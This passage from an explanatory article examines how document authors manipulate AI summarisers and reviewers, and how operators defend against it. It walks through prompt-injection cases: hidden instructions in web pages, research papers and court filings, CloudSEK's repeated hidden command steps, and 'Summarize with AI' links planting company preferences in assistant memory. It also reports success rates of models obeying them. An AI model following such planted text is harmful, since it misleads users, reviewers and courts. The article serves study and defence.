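A programmer may choose between these methods for convenience, but the choice can reduce the council report's share of the input from 88% to 20%. None of these shares is right for every purpose. The report may contain far more evidence than the letters, but a summary of who supports the closure should count the council only once. The report's share of the input also doesn't determine its influence on the summary, for the reasons that apply to attention. But if its main conclusion appears in many of its blocks, the second stage receives up to ten differently worded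 versions of that conclusion, which may look like agreement between sources.

Summarising in stages can also remove a minority view completely. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviews are negative and each block contains ten reviews. If every block has three negative reviews and the model summarises only the majority view, all ten block summaries will be positive, leaving no negative opinions for the final summary. If the 30 negative reviews instead fill three blocks, three of the ten block summaries will be negative. In an example from *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025), two questions about booking train tickets and one about cancelling a ticket became "Questions about booking train tickets," which omits the cancellation.

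Another design, incremental summarisation, updates a running summary with one block at a time:

y(i) = summary of y(i − 1) and x(i)

Information from the first block has to survive every later update. When Wan and colleagues used this method with GPT-4o, the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to switch to the newest document. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) addresses a similar problem in systems that merge retrieved passages. It points out that merging 16 passages into one, a pair at a time, can rewrite the earliest passage 15 times, while merging all pairs in parallel rewrites each passage only four times. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, its overall chance would be 21% in the first case and 66% in the second.

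Experiments on staging have had mixed results. Ravaut and colleagues tested both designs on texts whose important content came late. Both helped open models, particularly Mistral-7B, but not GPT-3.5. They worked well for scientific papers but seemed to make summaries of other texts worse. With GPT-4o, Wan and colleagues found that staged summaries were less faithful than single-pass summaries in every dataset they tested.

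Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, argue that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify false statements, since later merges build on summaries that may already contain errors. Llama 3.1 models produced better results when they were also given relevant passages from the source during merging. Models with million-token windows can summarize most inputs in one pass, though operators may still merge in stages to save money.

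Summarizing the bridge page in stages could remove the repetition or preserve it. If all the copies of the £4 million paragraph are in one block, the summary of that block may mention the figure only once. If the copies are in four different blocks, the figure could appear in four summaries, which may no longer have the identical wording that showed the paragraphs were copies.

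## Can the author of a document control its summary?

Every author has some control over a summary, because a summary should reflect what the author wrote. If a shopkeepers' association publishes a one-sided article about a bridge, an accurate summary will be one-sided too, ideally with the claims attributed to the association. It becomes a problem when the summary differs from what a careful person would take from the visible page. An author might cause that by including hidden text, text worded for a model instead of a person, or repeated text.

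### Instructions and biased content

An author can try to control a summary by adding an instruction for the model to follow or biased content for it to report. On the bridge page, the instruction might tell the summariser to begin with the lost trade, and the biased content might be three more sentences about struggling shops. A model trained to ignore instructions in documents may ignore the instruction, but it would still be expected to report the sentences, because they are part of the content it is summarising. Repetition could strengthen either method by making an instruction harder to ignore or making a claim look more important or better supported.

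Biased content can sway an AI reviewer without any hidden text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) had AI reviewers rate research papers before and after a rewrite of the abstract. The rewrite left the science unchanged and didn't require knowing which model would review the paper. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time. On a 10-point scale, it raised ratings by 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper, and the result was hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

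Success rose above 50% when the original AI review had suggested rejection. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because a paper with an unluckily low score tends to do better in any second review. Reviewing unaltered papers twice would show how much of the increase is due to chance.

Job applicants also seem to rely mostly on content rather than explicit instructions. Mohan Zhang and co-authors studied 196,682 real résumés and found that about 1% contained hidden text meant for AI systems, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. More than 90% of these roughly 2,000 résumés hid only keyword-filled text, with no explicit instruction. These figures measure how often applicants tried hidden text, not how often it got them an interview.

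Even a very short text can influence an AI's output. Digitalic's *Bastano 13 parole a dirottare la ricerca AI verso le truffe* (2026), an article in an Italian technology magazine, describes an experiment by three Cornell Tech researchers in which a single 13-word Reddit comment got AI research agents to cite the attacker's chosen sources and companies in 38% to 62% of cases.

### Prompt overdose

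In August 2025 the security company CloudSEK published a demonstration of what it calls prompt overdose, which means repeating hidden text so many times that it dominates a model's input. The test page showed a few harmless medical paragraphs. Its HTML also contained dozens of copies of steps for running a command on the user's own computer, all hidden by the page's styling. The command in the test did no damage, but a criminal could replace it with one that installs ransomware. The model only has to repeat the steps, not run them. The user may then follow them because they seem to come from a trusted assistant.

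CloudSEK mentions email clients and web services among the tools it tested, but shows results only for Sider.ai, a commercial summariser, and a browser extension it built itself. Both produced summaries containing the steps. Most of the summaries contained nothing else, though some added a short account of the visible text. CloudSEK doesn't report how many runs it did or which models the two tools used. If both tools called the same model, the extension's results add little to the evidence from Sider.ai.

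The page also contained a hidden instruction for the summariser to ignore everything except the section with the steps and output that section word for word. A model that followed this instruction would have produced the steps even if they appeared only once. Measuring the effect of the copies would take at least four kinds of run, and CloudSEK describes only one.

| Copies of the steps | Instruction to output only the steps | CloudSEK's result |
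|---|---|---|
| Dozens | Yes | The steps appeared in the summary |
| Dozens | No | Not reported |
| One | Yes | Not reported |
| One | No | Not reported |

If one copy with the instruction worked as often as dozens, the repetition would have added nothing. CloudSEK repeated the instruction too, so a complete test would also have to vary how many times the instruction appears.

Some summaries in CloudSEK's tests still included the visible paragraphs. This contradicts the strong version of CloudSEK's claim that repetition "ensures" the hidden text dominates the context window and pushes the legitimate content out of focus. CloudSEK also expects that better wording of the instruction could bring the success rate close to 100%, which would make wording an important part of the attack regardless of the number of copies.

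The copies also probably did not fill the context window. Fifty copies of a 60-token passage come to 3,000 tokens, or about 2% of a 128,000-token window. However, they would make up 91% of the input from a page with 300 tokens of visible text.

In controlled experiments, repeating a word or a claim often had an effect, but the effect usually levelled off and sometimes reversed. These results don't support the claim that repeating a hidden command "ensures" the model follows it either. Repetition could plausibly help sometimes, though a command from someone other than the user may behave differently from the words and claims tested.

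Repetition might also help simply because a summariser may receive only part of a page, and more copies increase the chance that at least one is included. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of reaching the model, at least one of five will reach it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Repetition could also put a copy in a position where the model is more likely to use it. In both cases, the model might need only one copy. To test this explanation, a researcher would need to record the exact text the model received, as well as the summary.

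### Web pages with one hidden instruction

*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* is better evidence of what a summariser does with a hidden instruction, because it compares altered pages with clean ones and involves no deliberate repetition. It used 282 web pages, half clean and half with an instruction hidden by one of eight techniques. One instruction told the model to write like a pirate, and the summary of a page of customer reviews began with a nautical greeting. The researchers read each summary to judge whether the model had followed the instruction. Llama 4 Scout followed it on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B IT on 22 (16%).

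All the successes came from four of the eight hiding techniques.

| Where the instruction was | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Page description in a meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Script element | 2 | 0 |
| Any of the other four places | 0 | 0 |

The researchers chose the technique for each page at random, so these counts aren't success rates and can't rank the techniques precisely. They suggest that the results depend heavily on the extractor. The models in this test received the full HTML source, but the extractors that Saxton tried drop comments, and an extractor that keeps only the text between tags would also drop meta descriptions. Without the successes from comments and meta descriptions, Llama would have followed at most 12 of the 140 instructions (9%) and Gemma at most 9 (6%), assuming the other results stayed the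 same.

The models also received the text visible in a browser. Standard methods of extracting that text often omit blocks with display turned off but keep transparent text, because the browser still lays it out on the page. The transparent instructions may therefore have reached the models twice, which could be one reason they worked and blocks with display turned off did not, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

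The researchers also measured how similar each altered page's summary was to the summary of its clean version. The average similarity in meaning was 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, although Llama followed nearly twice as many instructions. The measure therefore probably picks up a lot of ordinary variation between summaries. Comparing two summaries of the same clean page would show how much summaries vary without an attack.

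A summary in pirate speech shows that the model followed the document's instruction, but readers would notice it at once. An author who wants to deceive them needs a summary that looks normal and contains a false or slanted claim. The paper mentions factual misrepresentation among the observed changes but gives no separate count of it.

### Instructions to AI reviewers

A reviewer who pastes a research paper into a chatbot gives the paper's authors a chance to influence the review. Like a summary, a review condenses a long document, but it also contains a verdict. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding instructions in 100 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two major machine-learning conferences, and uploading the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. In 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%.

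Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, a blog post about the study, gives results for several kinds of instruction.

| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 92.88% | 85.63% |
| Write a negative review | 52.75% | 79.00% |
| Refuse to write a review | 80.25% | 89.75% |
| Insert a phrase that identifies the text as AI-written | 90.25% | 88.75% |

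The phrase in the last row looked normal but had Cyrillic letters in place of some Latin ones, so a program could find it, but a person probably wouldn't notice the substitution. Conference organisers could use such a phrase to detect reviewers who break the rules by relying on a chatbot.

According to Search Engine Journal, Torrielli and colleagues published a larger version in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. It used 100 papers, three positions in the document and five runs of each test, and produced 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, refuse the task or send the reviewer to an outside website succeeded more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. The identifying phrase appeared in 94.27% of ChatGPT's outputs and 88.17% of Gemini's. The higher rates might come from newer versions of the chatbots, different wording of the instructions or a different way of judging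 success.

### Success rates and effects

A 98% success rate for positive reviews doesn't mean that the hidden instruction caused 98% of them, because chatbots often review papers favourably anyway. The effect of the instruction is the difference it makes:

effect = P(positive review | hidden instruction) − P(positive review | original paper)

If a chatbot would have praised 90% of the original papers, a 98% success rate would mean an effect of only 8 percentage points. Refusals and links to an outside website are better evidence that a chatbot followed instructions, because it would very rarely produce either without them.

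*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of a hidden prompt from a real paper, which asked for a positive review that mentioned no negatives. GPT-4o's review was positive but mentioned negatives anyway. GPT-4o also gave very high ratings to papers without any tampering, which it was given five times each, so the researchers couldn't attribute the praise to the prompt.

Torrielli's post compares the tone of the altered reviews with that of human reviews, which isn't the right baseline for this question. On a scale from −1 to 1, ChatGPT's reviews averaged 0.967 when the hidden instruction asked for praise. Human reviews averaged 0.827 for accepted papers and 0.816 for rejected ones, so the score is a poor indicator of whether a reviewer recommends acceptance. The results for negative instructions are more convincing, because these instructions lowered the average to 0.254 for ChatGPT and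 −0.007 for Gemini, far below either group of human reviews.

The user's request can also affect whether a hidden prompt works. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports an informal test in which hidden prompts didn't change the output when he explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. This suggests that hidden prompts work partly because a request for "a review" leaves the tone open, so a hidden request for praise doesn't contradict the user.

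Small changes to the hidden text can matter too. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, describes a test on a paper with a hidden prompt. Perplexity praised the paper and repeated the hidden text word for word. ChatGPT first called the text "a significant integrity violation", but became much more enthusiastic after a slight rewording. One test can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation between answers, but it shows why CloudSEK's result needs a control for wording.

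### Where the instruction stands

In Torrielli and colleagues' first study, instructions at the beginning of a paper succeeded more often than those at the end, by 13.55 percentage points for ChatGPT and 9.95 for Gemini. Torrielli suggests that models give early text more weight when identifying their task. This seems plausible for instructions, but it may not hold for claims, since several of the experiments on conflicting claims found an advantage for the last one.

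Position can't have mattered as much for the most successful instructions in the larger study. If an instruction's success rate averaged above 98% across three equally tested positions, it must have succeeded more than 94% of the time even in the worst position, since the rates for the other two can't exceed 100%. Early placement therefore seems to help most when an instruction has a substantial chance of failing.

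Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, also found an effect of position, but only in some circumstances. In about 40,000 trials, they hid instructions in documents that models had to grade. The instructions had negligible effects on most of the leading models, but a long instruction did affect Gemini 3 Pro when it was at the beginning or in the middle of a longer paper. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible.

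These results differ greatly from success rates above 98%. One possible reason is that Wanjura and colleagues measured changes in grades, whereas Torrielli and colleagues measured whether the output did what the instruction asked. The wording also differed. Torrielli and colleagues disguised their instructions as internal notes or formal system directives, while the Wharton report concludes that leading models resist simple injections. A high success rate in one test therefore can't be assumed for another task, even one that looks similar.

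### Attempts and successes in the world

Reports of hidden text outside the laboratory often don't show whether any model obeyed it. In July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden prompts in preprints by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin later identified 18 such manuscripts. Some of the researchers said the prompts were traps for reviewers who used AI, but Lin rejected that defence because the prompts were requests for praise. Someone setting a trap would more naturally tell the AI not to review the paper.

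Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such prompts have since reached journals. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes one case, in which Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted instructions for an AI reviewer. The paper's publication alone doesn't show that the instructions worked, because human reviewers may have read it and liked it.

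The best evidence that hidden instructions can work comes from people who used them to catch rule-breakers. The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, put hidden prompts in all the submitted papers. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that they then rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers who had broken the rules on AI use. Hidden instructions therefore influenced hundreds of real reviews. The success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot but escaped detection because it ignored the instruction or they removed the telltale text.

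It also doesn't show that authors could get favourable verdicts just as easily. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a similar trap used by NeurIPS, in which hidden prompts asked for certain stock phrases. A model can include a bland phrase without contradicting the paper or the reviewer's request, and the reviewer is unlikely to notice it. Giving a paper praise it hasn't earned is a bigger departure from the reviewer's request.

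The NeurIPS trap misled an honest reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer. He saw the hidden text after converting the papers to Word documents, and at first rejected one paper because he assumed its authors had added the text. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Neither he nor a model could have determined from the text alone who had added it.

Two court cases are clearer examples of failed attempts. In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type scattered through it. According to Search Engine Journal, the instructions told any AI model processing the filing to agree with it. The court noticed unusual amounts of white space, and the judge sanctioned him on 6 August. The man said he had been checking whether the court used AI. In the decision, the judge wrote that the attempt had "failed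 to strike a target" but was still improper.

In Brazil, a labour-court system called Galileu flagged white text in a petition and blocked it from being processed. According to *Prompt injection negli atti giudiziari*, an article in the Italian security publication Cyber Security 360, the text told an AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to dispute its documents. Such an instruction would be most useful against an opponent who drafted the reply with AI. The judge imposed a penalty of 10% of the value of the claim. Litigants tried this in both cases, but neither case shows a model misrepresenting a document.

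### Buttons that plant preferences in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence an assistant's later answers as well as the summary. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The prompts were behind buttons or links with labels such as "Summarize with AI". The attack has four steps:

1. A user clicks the button, expecting a summary of the page.
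2. The link opens the user's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
3. If the attack works, the assistant saves this to its memory, where it keeps the user's preferences and other facts for future conversations.
4. In a later conversation about a related subject, the program puts the saved text into the model's context, and the model may favour the company.

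In this attack, the instruction arrives in the user's message rather than in the web page, so the role markers label it as the user's words. Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages would therefore not be enough to stop the attack. The summary may be accurate, which gives the user little reason to suspect anything.

Text that the company plants in memory once can also reappear in the context of many later conversations. No long web page dilutes its effect there, and the assistant may treat it as a preference the user has expressed. Some prompts planted entire advertisements, with product features and selling points.

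Microsoft counted only attempts. It showed on an invented website that an assistant could save such a preference, but it doesn't report how many users clicked the real buttons, how many assistants saved the text, or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. But the attempts came from real businesses, and software for adding the buttons is freely available, so many more companies could easily do the same.

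### What happens when hidden text gets through

Four instructions on Saxton's page about bin collections reached the assistant. They were in a block with display turned off, white text, a one-pixel element and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The assistant acted on none of them.

Text addressed to an AI isn't always malicious. Saxton found two examples among the real sources he assessed in autumn 2026. One was in a software project's introductory file, and the other was in a company's technical documentation, which contained an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. A summariser would raise false alarms if it treated every such sentence as an attack, but following every helpful-looking suggestion would let strangers choose what it reads.

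In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes a test in which assistants resisted some hidden text but not all of it. He and his collaborators made two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical. One contained invisible text, including a sixth problem, a request that the AI identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. They gave each PDF to Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

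Neither assistant obviously complied with the strange requests, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex said it was treating embedded notes for AI systems as content, not as instructions, and then solved the sixth problem too. Neither assistant added a problem when given the clean quiz.

Each assistant was run only once on each version, so the results can't give a failure rate. They do show how difficult it can be to separate instructions from content. "Solve this equation" is an instruction, but it is also what a quiz contains. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, so solving every problem in the file was a reasonable reading of that request, and the hidden problem could change the task without telling the assistant to disobey anyone.

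A hidden claim could affect a summary in the same way. Saxton's page included an instruction for the assistant to say that the subscription was free. He didn't test a hidden statement that it would be free from next month. Such a statement contains no instruction, though a model could still detect that it conflicts with the visible price of £52.

The hidden copies of the £4 million paragraph on the bridge page repeat a claim already in the visible text. A check for suspicious commands would find nothing wrong with them. A summary that gave the figure would be faithful to the visible article, so the copies could distort only the summary's emphasis.

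## What makes a system that reads untrusted documents less open to manipulation?

An operator can try to limit the influence of the hidden copies on the bridge page when the program extracts the page's text, when it combines documents, when the model reads the result, or when the program decides what the model may do next.

### Extracting what a reader would see

An extractor that applies a page's styling reduces the five copies of the £4 million paragraph to the one a reader sees. It also removes many hidden instructions, including the comments and page descriptions that accounted for most of the successful attacks on Llama 4 Scout in the test with 282 web pages.

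Some hidden text still gets through, such as transparent text and white text on a white background. A program can check each element's colour, opacity and size and drop anything nobody could read. It can also read the text from an image of the page, which comes closest to what a person sees but takes far more computation.

Strict extraction can lose text that readers need, such as an answer in a section that opens with a click, or an image description, which may be all that a blind reader gets. It also doesn't prevent manipulation through visible text, such as Gal's rewritten abstracts, which raised the ratings AI reviewers gave.

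### Removing copies without removing evidence

If the extractor passes on four copies of a paragraph, a program can delete three of them by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) for each paragraph and dropping any paragraph whose hash has already occurred. This completely removes the effect of exact copies, because the model receives the same tokens as it would from a page without the repetition.

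The benefit of removing duplicate documents can be large. Liu, Zhou and Wang found that showing a model four copies of a document instead of one shifted six models' choices by 9 to 52 percentage points. The two largest models, with about 14 billion parameters, were among the most affected, with shifts of 31 to 52 points. When three of the models wrote an answer and a sentence of explanation, copying still shifted the answer by 16 to 21 points.

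A copy with one changed word has a different hash, so programs also measure how much two texts overlap. A common method lists every run of five consecutive words in each text and computes

J = (runs that both texts contain) / (distinct runs that at least one text contains)

Changing one word in the middle of an 80-word paragraph alters five of its 76 five-word runs, so the Jaccard similarity between the two versions is 71/81, or about 0.88. An operator who treats everything above 0.75 as a copy would catch the edited version.

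But the same rule can delete real corroboration. Suppose two newspapers print the same 400-word agency report about the bridge, and each adds 50 words from its own interview with a different shopkeeper. J = 396/496, or 0.80, so the program deletes one article, including the interview. If both shopkeepers expect to lose trade, half of the independent evidence is gone, and the model's input contains no sign of it. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would keep the interview, but a hostile author could then avoid detection by changing two words. Copies that have each been reworded by a language model will fall below almost any threshold.

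### Grouping records by origin

Grouping avoids some of this loss. The program puts records with the same origin into one group, drops exact copies within the group, keeps every passage that adds information, and gives the model one record per group. In the newspaper example, the agency report would appear once and both interviews would remain.

The passages a program keeps this way still have an effect. In Liu, Zhou and Wang's tests, a record with four different passages from one source had 3 to 30 points more influence than a record with only one of them.

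The system has to keep track of which passages share an origin, because telling the model only how many origins there are leaves out part of the evidence. Suppose four passages come from two origins, and two of the passages put the lost trade at £4 million while the other two put it at £1 million. If one origin produced both £4 million passages and the other produced both £1 million passages, the two sources disagree with each other. If each origin produced one passage with each figure, both sources contradict themselves.

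Liu, Zhou and Wang also give a limit on the damage from grouping errors. If a program adds up the contributions of the groups, and no group can contribute more than B, then

change in the total ≤ B · D

where D is the number of groups that appear in the correct grouping or the mistaken one but not in both. Splitting one group into four removes one group and creates four, so D = 5. A conclusion with a lead larger than B · D is safe from that mistake. This limit applies to the program's sum, however, and not to a language model that reads the groups, since models sometimes react to divisions in the text in unpredictable ways.

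The main weakness is that someone has to group the passages by origin, which can't always be determined from the text alone. Schuster and colleagues trained a model to discount repetition. This doesn't require a separate grouping step, but it reduced the bias without eliminating it.

### Answering from each document separately

Another safeguard is to have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers, so that a hostile document can't affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which is based on this idea.

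For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. Suppose h of the documents are hostile. The hostile documents can add at most h votes to a wrong answer, so the right answer is certain to win if, among the honest documents,

votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up > h

If three of ten documents are hostile and the other seven all support the right answer, the right answer wins 7 to 3. If one of those seven contains an error that supports the attacker's answer, the right answer still wins 6 to 4. If two do, the result is a tie.

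Copies can defeat this method unless the program groups the documents first, as the next table shows. Votes for the honest answer come first.

| Ten documents | One vote per document | One vote per group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 independent honest, 3 independent hostile | 7–3 | 7–3 |
| 4 independent honest, 6 copies of one hostile | 4–6 | 4–1 |
| 4 copies of one honest, 6 copies of one hostile | 4–6 | 1–1 |
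| 4 independent honest, 6 hostile rewordings that grouping misses | 4–6 | 4–6 |

Grouping doesn't always favour the honest side. In the third row it produces a tie, which is correct because there is one source on each side.

Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG handles this in four steps:

1. The model answers from each passage, or says that it doesn't know.
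2. The program extracts keywords from each answer and counts a keyword at most once per answer.
3. It drops every keyword with a count below min(0.2n, 3), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
4. The model receives the remaining keywords in alphabetical order, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

With ten answers the threshold is 2, so it takes two hostile passages to get a new keyword through, no matter how often a single passage repeats it.

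A second version combines probabilities instead of keywords. At each step, the program computes the next token's probabilities from each passage separately and adds them up. A probability can't exceed 1, so each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, with one hostile passage among ten. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

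| Model and attack | All passages together | Keywords | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, planted instruction | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, planted false claim | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B, planted instruction | 97% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B, planted false claim | 76% | 11% | 3% |

The method worked against false claims as well as instructions. Under attack, the models answered 56% to 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% to 16% when they read all the passages together. Xiang and colleagues also proved that, for 31% to 38% of the questions, no text in one hostile passage could make the answer wrong. The proven figure is lower because it covers every possible attack, whereas they tested only two kinds in the experiment.

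The answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, rather than ten times, because each call to the model contains only one passage.

If five of the ten passages are hostile, no guarantee remains. Xiang and colleagues assume that a search engine will rarely return that many, which is reasonable for an author with one website but less so for an author with dozens. A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), draws several sets of three passages and combines the model's internal vectors for them. Its default test has one hostile passage out of eight (20%, rounded down), so this setting is no harder.

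Answering from each document separately is also less suitable for summaries. When the models wrote short biographies, the keyword version lowered Mistral-7B's score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 even without an attack, and the probability version lowered it to 71.2. Voting also removes anything that only one document reports, whether true or false, and a good summary often needs accurate details that appear in only one document.

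For product reviews, a simpler design may be enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model read each review alone and report only on fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". An ordinary program then adds up the results. If a review contains a command to recommend a rival product, the command isn't passed on, because it doesn't fit any of the categories. A reviewer can still write a review that fits every category, but an ordinary glowing review would do the same. On the kettle page, seven copies of one customer's review would still count seven times, so this design needs grouping as well.

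### Marking documents as data

None of these methods for combining answers helps when the user asks about a single page, because there is only one answer. The model then has to distinguish the user's request from any instructions on the page.

Spotlighting marks a document's text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions it should follow. In one version, the program puts an unusual character between all the words of the document and tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Because the mark runs through the whole document, the document's author can't escape it by writing a fake ending, which might work if there were only a single marker at each end. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened standing instructions and a separate detector.

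Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. In instruction-hierarchy training, the model is trained on examples where texts of different rank conflict, and it learns to follow the higher-ranked text.

Two related methods train models to ignore any instructions in data. StruQ separates the instructions from the data with special tokens and deletes those tokens from incoming documents so that a document's author can't forge them. It then trains the model on documents with planted instructions, using the answer to the user's request as the target. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to such inputs, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

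Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify this kind of training as heuristic, meaning it makes attacks harder but does not guarantee protection. Defences that do well on fixed tests have often done worse against attackers who adapt to them.

Even perfect training of this kind would leave false claims alone, because reporting what a page says is part of summarising it.

### How well current models resist planted instructions

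AI companies publish figures on resistance to manipulation in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most useful comparison is a test by the security company Gray Swan, because it subjects many models to the same kind of attack. The table combines results from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, with the Opus 4.8 figure from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

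| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38% (1 − 0.969^15), so successes seem to cluster in certain situations. An attacker who finds one of these situations can probably use it repeatedly.

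The setting in which a model operates matters even more. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%.

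In the Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.8 had a 5.5% success rate within 15 attempts. According to VentureBeat, when the model controlled a web browser and reasoned before acting, 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The rate could be higher in practice because real attackers look for scenarios that testers missed.

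OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, which is about an 18-fold drop in failures. It also reports 99.99% for conflicts in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. These are averages over single queries, so they aren't comparable with the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the model may do worse against other styles of attack. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an injection in a page that 10,000 people ask the model to summarise would still succeed about 21 times.

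These figures all measure whether a model follows planted instructions. A page that repeats a claim but contains no instructions could change every summary of that page without affecting the figures.

### Limiting what the model may do

Training can't rule out failures, so the operator can restrict what happens when the model follows a planted instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that once a model has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to cause a harmful action.

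One defense is to fix the system's actions before the model reads any untrusted documents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another step or, in this plan, change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

A stricter version turns the plan into a small program, as in the CaMeL system by Debenedetti and colleagues. For a summariser, the program might look like this:

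```
page = fetch(link)
summary = reader("Summarise this page in one paragraph", page)
show(summary, user)
```

The main model writes these lines from the user's request and never sees the page. A second model reads the page but has no tools, so it can't follow an instruction on the page to delete the user's files. The main model can pass the summary along under the name `summary` without reading it, so an instruction that survives in the summary doesn't reach the main model either.

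Fixed plans don't work when the right action depends on the text. An assistant can't complete "do the tasks due today on my list" without reading the list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, address this with FIDES, a system that labels data. Anything from the public web or an outside email is labeled untrusted, and so is whatever the model derives from it. Before each action, an ordinary program checks the labels against the operator's rules. For example, a rule may forbid sending email to an outside address whenever untrusted text is in the model's context.

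To avoid blocking too much, FIDES stores untrusted text in variables that the main model can't see. When the main model needs information from a variable, a separate model reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format. If the format allows only yes or no, the answer may be wrong, but it can't contain a new instruction.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. Without the rules, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough to stop them. Under the same rules and with GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent. With the reasoning model o1, it completed 16% more. Without the rules, FIDES's extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

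Both approaches rely on the user's own message being trustworthy. It may not be, because the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put text from the company behind the button into the user's message. An operator could address this by labelling text from a link as untrusted until the user confirms it, and by requiring permission for changes to the assistant's memory. However, people who see many confirmation requests tend to approve them without reading.

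### Why safe actions don't make a summary true

In the three-line program above, the page can't influence which actions the system takes, because the program would be the same for any page. The same guarantee for the summary would require

summary(page A) = summary(page B), for every pair of pages

A system that documents couldn't influence at all would give the same summary whatever the document said. A summary is useful only because it depends on the document, so whoever writes the document can influence the summary. Restricting the system's tools stops it from deleting files but not from reporting a false figure or overstating a minor point.

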